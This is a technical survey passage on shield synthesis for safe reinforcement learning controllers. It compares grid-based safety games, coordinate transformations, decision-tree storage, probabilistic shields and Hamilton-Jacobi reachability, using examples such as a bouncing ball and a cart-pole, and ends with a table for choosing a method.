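*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a plant circles the origin at a constant distance, around a disc-shaped obstacle. Every state outside the obstacle is safe forever, but on a coarse grid the safety game marks every cell unsafe.

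For example, suppose the cells are squares with sides of length 1, covering −2 to 2 in both directions, and the obstacle touches only the four cells around the origin. Each step turns the state clockwise by about 69 degrees.

1. The state (1, 0) lies outside those four cells but moves to (0.36, −0.93), which is inside one of them. The algorithm removes the cell containing (1, 0) and, for the same reason, all eight cells that share an edge with the central four.
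2. The state (1, 1), in a corner cell, moves to (1.29, −0.57), which is in one of the eight cells just removed. The corner cells therefore go as well, and nothing is left.

The ring-shaped polynomial certificate of degree 4 described earlier proves safety for this kind of motion. So a game shield is more permissive when its grid is fine enough or fits the motion well. Otherwise, a program shield can be more permissive.

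### Are finite models still too coarse or too large?

Zhu and colleagues made this objection in 2019, adding that automated tools for building finite models often took hours even for simple systems with four variables. Brorholt and colleagues have since answered part of the objection.

Their 2023 method builds the game by simulation. It places evenly spaced points in every cell, simulates each action from each point for one control period, and records which cells the plant reaches. One of their plants is a bouncing ball that loses a random share of its speed at each bounce and must never come to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the controller decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Computing the shield took 19 minutes with 3.6 million cells and 16 points per cell.

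Simulation can miss a next state, though, and every missed state makes the plant look safer than it is. On a grid of 900,000 cells with only four points per cell, the finished shield let a test run become unsafe. With 16 points per cell there were no unsafe runs in a million. (The published table gives a lower bound of 99.9999 percent on the probability of safety, but a million clean runs support only about 99.9995 percent at the stated confidence.)

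Brorholt and colleagues also built the ball's shield with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. This shield is proved safe, but building it took 41 hours, and on the 900,000-cell grid the tool couldn't establish that a safe strategy existed. For this plant, with only two continuous variables, the 2019 objection still holds if the shield has to be proved safe, but not if extensive testing is enough.

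Changing the coordinates shrinks the grid. The circling plant becomes easy in polar coordinates, because its distance from the origin never changes and cell boundaries can follow its path. For the ball, the 2024 paper replaces height p with mechanical energy, 9.81p + ½v², which stays constant while the ball is in the air. This reduces the grid from 520,000 cells to 650. The other variable has to be velocity. With energy and height, every cell comes out unsafe, because they don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

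No such constant was available for the cart-pole, so the researchers looked for a useful coordinate by experiment. They stopped the algorithm after three rounds on a coarse grid, before it had removed every cell, and saw that the boundary between allowed and forbidden actions followed a curve. They fitted a cubic polynomial to that curve and measured angular velocity from it instead of from zero. A 20-by-20 grid, which had failed completely in the original coordinates, then produced a shield.

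Storage has become less of a problem too. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangles and store the result as a decision tree. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the grid, so this step adds no error. This table puts together the results of the three papers:

| Plant and method | Year | Cells | Synthesis time | Size as a decision tree |
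|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, sampled | 2023 | 3,600,000 | 19 min | not reported |
| Ball, proved with JuliaReach | 2023 | 3,600,000 | 41 h | not reported |
| Ball, energy coordinates | 2024 | 650 | 1.3 s | 49 nodes |
| Satellite with obstacles, original coordinates | 2024 | 176,400 | 161 s | 4,913 nodes |
| Satellite with obstacles, polar coordinates | 2024 | 27,300 | 10 s | 544 nodes |
| Cart-pole, original coordinates | 2024 | 900 | 0.5 s | 99 nodes |
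| Cart-pole, fitted coordinates | 2024 | 400 | 0.2 s | 32 nodes |
| Ball, Uppaal Coshy | 2025 | 1,430,000 | 218 s, plus 53 s to merge | 2,972 regions |
| Voltage converter, Uppaal Coshy | 2025 | 136,800 | 1,430 s, plus 21 s to merge | 571 regions |

The ball's speed-up is probably nearer 100 times than the three orders of magnitude reported in the 2024 paper. The paper compares 19 minutes with 1.3 seconds, but the 19 minutes appears to be the 2023 time for 3.6 million cells, not for the 520,000 in the comparison. The 900,000-cell grid, with the same number of points per cell, took 2 minutes and 14 seconds, which is about 100 times as long as 1.3 seconds.

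A tree with 2,972 regions needs no plant model to make a decision and, if it is well balanced, only about 12 comparisons. A compact game shield may therefore be faster at run time than VRL's polynomial test, although the papers don't report the time per decision.

The 2025 shields also come from simulation. None of them allowed an unsafe run in 10,000 trials, which supports a safety probability of at least 99.95 percent per run. (The paper's summary prints 99.47 percent, which seems to have lost a digit.)

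### The number of variables

With 100 cells per axis, a grid has 10⁸ cells for 4 variables and 10³² for 16. The 4-variable grid is difficult but feasible. If the 2023 method kept its speed per simulation, 10⁸ cells with four points per axis would take about six days. No computer could store the table for 16 variables. Using two cells per axis would reduce the 16-variable grid to 65,536 cells, but each cell would span half the range of every variable, which is almost certainly too coarse to find a safe action.

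VRL produced shields for plants with 16 and 18 variables, because its polynomials grow far more slowly than a grid as variables are added. The 2019 objection about size still applies to plants like these.

A safety game only has to cover the variables that affect safety, which may be far fewer than the plant has. The cart-pole has four variables, but the 2024 shield only had to keep the pole's angle within about 12 degrees, so its grid covers only the angle and the angular velocity. VRL's cart-pole also had to stay within 0.3 metres of its starting point, so a game for it would need all four variables.

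A designer may also be able to split a large plant into small games. In a platoon, each car could treat the car ahead as an opponent that may brake or accelerate at any moment, and keep a gap that is safe in the worst case. Each game would have three variables, the gap and the two speeds, as in the cruise control task. The cars would probably keep longer gaps than they would under a shield with access to the whole platoon's plans. The designer would also have to check that each car's allowed actions fit the assumptions in the game for the car behind.

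Another line of work avoids grids by letting the specification contain arithmetic. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodriguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows formulas to compare real-valued variables instead of using only true-or-false labels. The method finds which combinations of comparisons can hold together and solves a game over those combinations. At run time, a constraint solver finds specific values, if possible close to what the network proposed. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on proving that such a shield always has a safe action available. These shields can handle both timing rules and continuous actions. But the designer must write any information they use about the plant into the formula, so complicated motion can make the formula hard to solve.

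### Comparing the two in practice

Neither Zhu and colleagues, who tested program shields, nor Brorholt and colleagues, who tested game shields, compared the two kinds. Shi and colleagues compared Aegis only with VRL. The two cart-poles are the most similar plants in these studies, but they have different limits, and the 2024 version accepts only two actions, a push of 10 newtons to the left or right.

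The reported intervention rates don't show which shield to choose. The 13.5 interventions in the cruise control test can't be converted to a percentage without knowing how many decisions that figure covers, and VRL's rate (at most 1.9 percent of steps in the main tests) comes from a different network, limits and plant. A fair test would build both shields for one plant with two or three variables and measure each with the procedure described earlier.

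### Continuous actions and random disturbances

A grid game needs a finite list of actions, while VRL's programs can return any number. One solution is to make each action in the game a range, such as "a push of between 10 and 12", and let the environment choose the exact value. If the range is allowed, every push in it is safe, and the network's own number can pass through unchanged. This is better than rounding the network's output to the nearest listed action, which would change almost every action, including the safe ones. Using ranges makes the shield less permissive, because it has to reject a whole range if any push in it is dangerous. It also takes much more computation with several actuators, since ten ranges for each of four actuators make 10,000 combinations.

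Both kinds of shield normally assume the worst possible disturbance, so if a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, even with a tiny probability, both methods may fail to find any safe states.

Probabilistic shields allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks those above a threshold. In tests on a slippery cliff beside lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent at different minimum distances from the edge. For a task with an opponent to avoid, the threshold was zero, as in an ordinary safety game.

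A user should find out whether the shield applies such a threshold to each decision separately. If it does, an agent could take a 1 percent risk a hundred times, and its chance of failing at least once would be about 63 percent.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk over a fixed period. From every state in its set, some strategy keeps the plant inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Much as in a safety game, the calculation starts with all the safe states and repeatedly discards those where even the best strategy falls short of 1 − ε. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, renewing the strategy every 100 steps keeps the plant safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

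Their method estimates these probabilities from recorded data. It still needs an initial safe set and a list of known features for building the transition probabilities. The guarantee holds when the set is fixed beforehand and the data are collected independently. Hashimoto and colleagues caution that a shield that keeps updating from the same data needs a further argument to count as certified.

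### What each proof takes for granted

A program shield's proof relies on the plant's equations, while a safety-game shield's proof applies to the real plant only if the finite model includes every transition the plant can make. Extra transitions in the model make the shield more cautious, but a missing one can make it unsafe.

In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins if the plant does something the model excludes. The shield is therefore not required to protect the plant from that point on, so the prediction alarm described earlier is useful here too.

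The shield also depends on an assumption about what happens outside the grid. A ball can rise above the highest cell, and Uppaal Coshy lets the user declare that leaving the grid is always safe, always unsafe, or an error. Declaring it safe gives the network more freedom, because the shield then doesn't have to stop the network from hitting a fast ball. This choice is justified only if somebody has shown that leaving the grid can't lead to a safety violation.

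### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The continuous counterpart of a safety game is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, the method behind the quadrotor tests described earlier. Instead of marking each state safe or lost, it computes the smallest margin that the controller can be sure of keeping from there on. In discrete steps, the margin V satisfies

V(s) = min( l(s), maxₐ min_d V(s′) )

where l(s) is the current distance to the unsafe states, a is the controller's action and d is the environment's response. On the track, without ice, l(s) is 4 minus the position. V is 0 at (3, 1), because the vehicle is about to reach position 4, and 1 at (3, 0), where it can stay. At (2, 1) the controller can choose between those two outcomes, so V is 1. The safe states are those where V is positive, the same seven as before.

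In continuous time this becomes a partial differential equation. Its solution gives the largest safe set for the plant model itself, with continuous actions and no program to choose, so in principle this is the most permissive of the three methods. But the standard solvers store V on a grid, which grows in the same way with the number of variables. With 100 points per axis, five variables need 10¹⁰ points.

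A computer with 100 times the capacity can handle only one more variable at that resolution, so the 2019 limit of about five variables is still a sensible planning figure for a grid solver. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained a neural network to approximate V and applied it to problems with nine and ten variables. The approximate margin can be positive where the true margin is negative, so a shield built on it needs a separate check before it counts as proved.

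### A decision table

The variables to count are the ones that affect safety. Several rows may apply to the same plant.

| Situation | Shield to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The rule concerns order or timing | A safety game with an automaton | The finite model includes every response of the real plant |
| Two or three variables and a short list of actions | A grid game, in coordinates that follow the plant's motion | Whether the transitions come from proved bounds or from samples |
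| The plant bounces, switches or jumps | A grid game | Rare events that the simulations may have missed |
| Up to about five variables, continuous actions, and the network needs as much freedom as possible | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Numerical error near the edge of the safe set |
| A nearly linear plant with simple limits on each variable | A linear program with its admissible set as the runtime test | The largest error of the linear model |
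| Six or more variables, smooth equations and a region to avoid | A program shield with a polynomial invariant, as in VRL | The certificate, using exact or interval arithmetic |
| Disturbances without a firm bound, and some risk is acceptable | A probabilistic shield | Whether the stated risk is per decision, per period or per run |
| Many variables and a timing rule | A program shield for the region and a small game for the timing | Some action always satisfies both |
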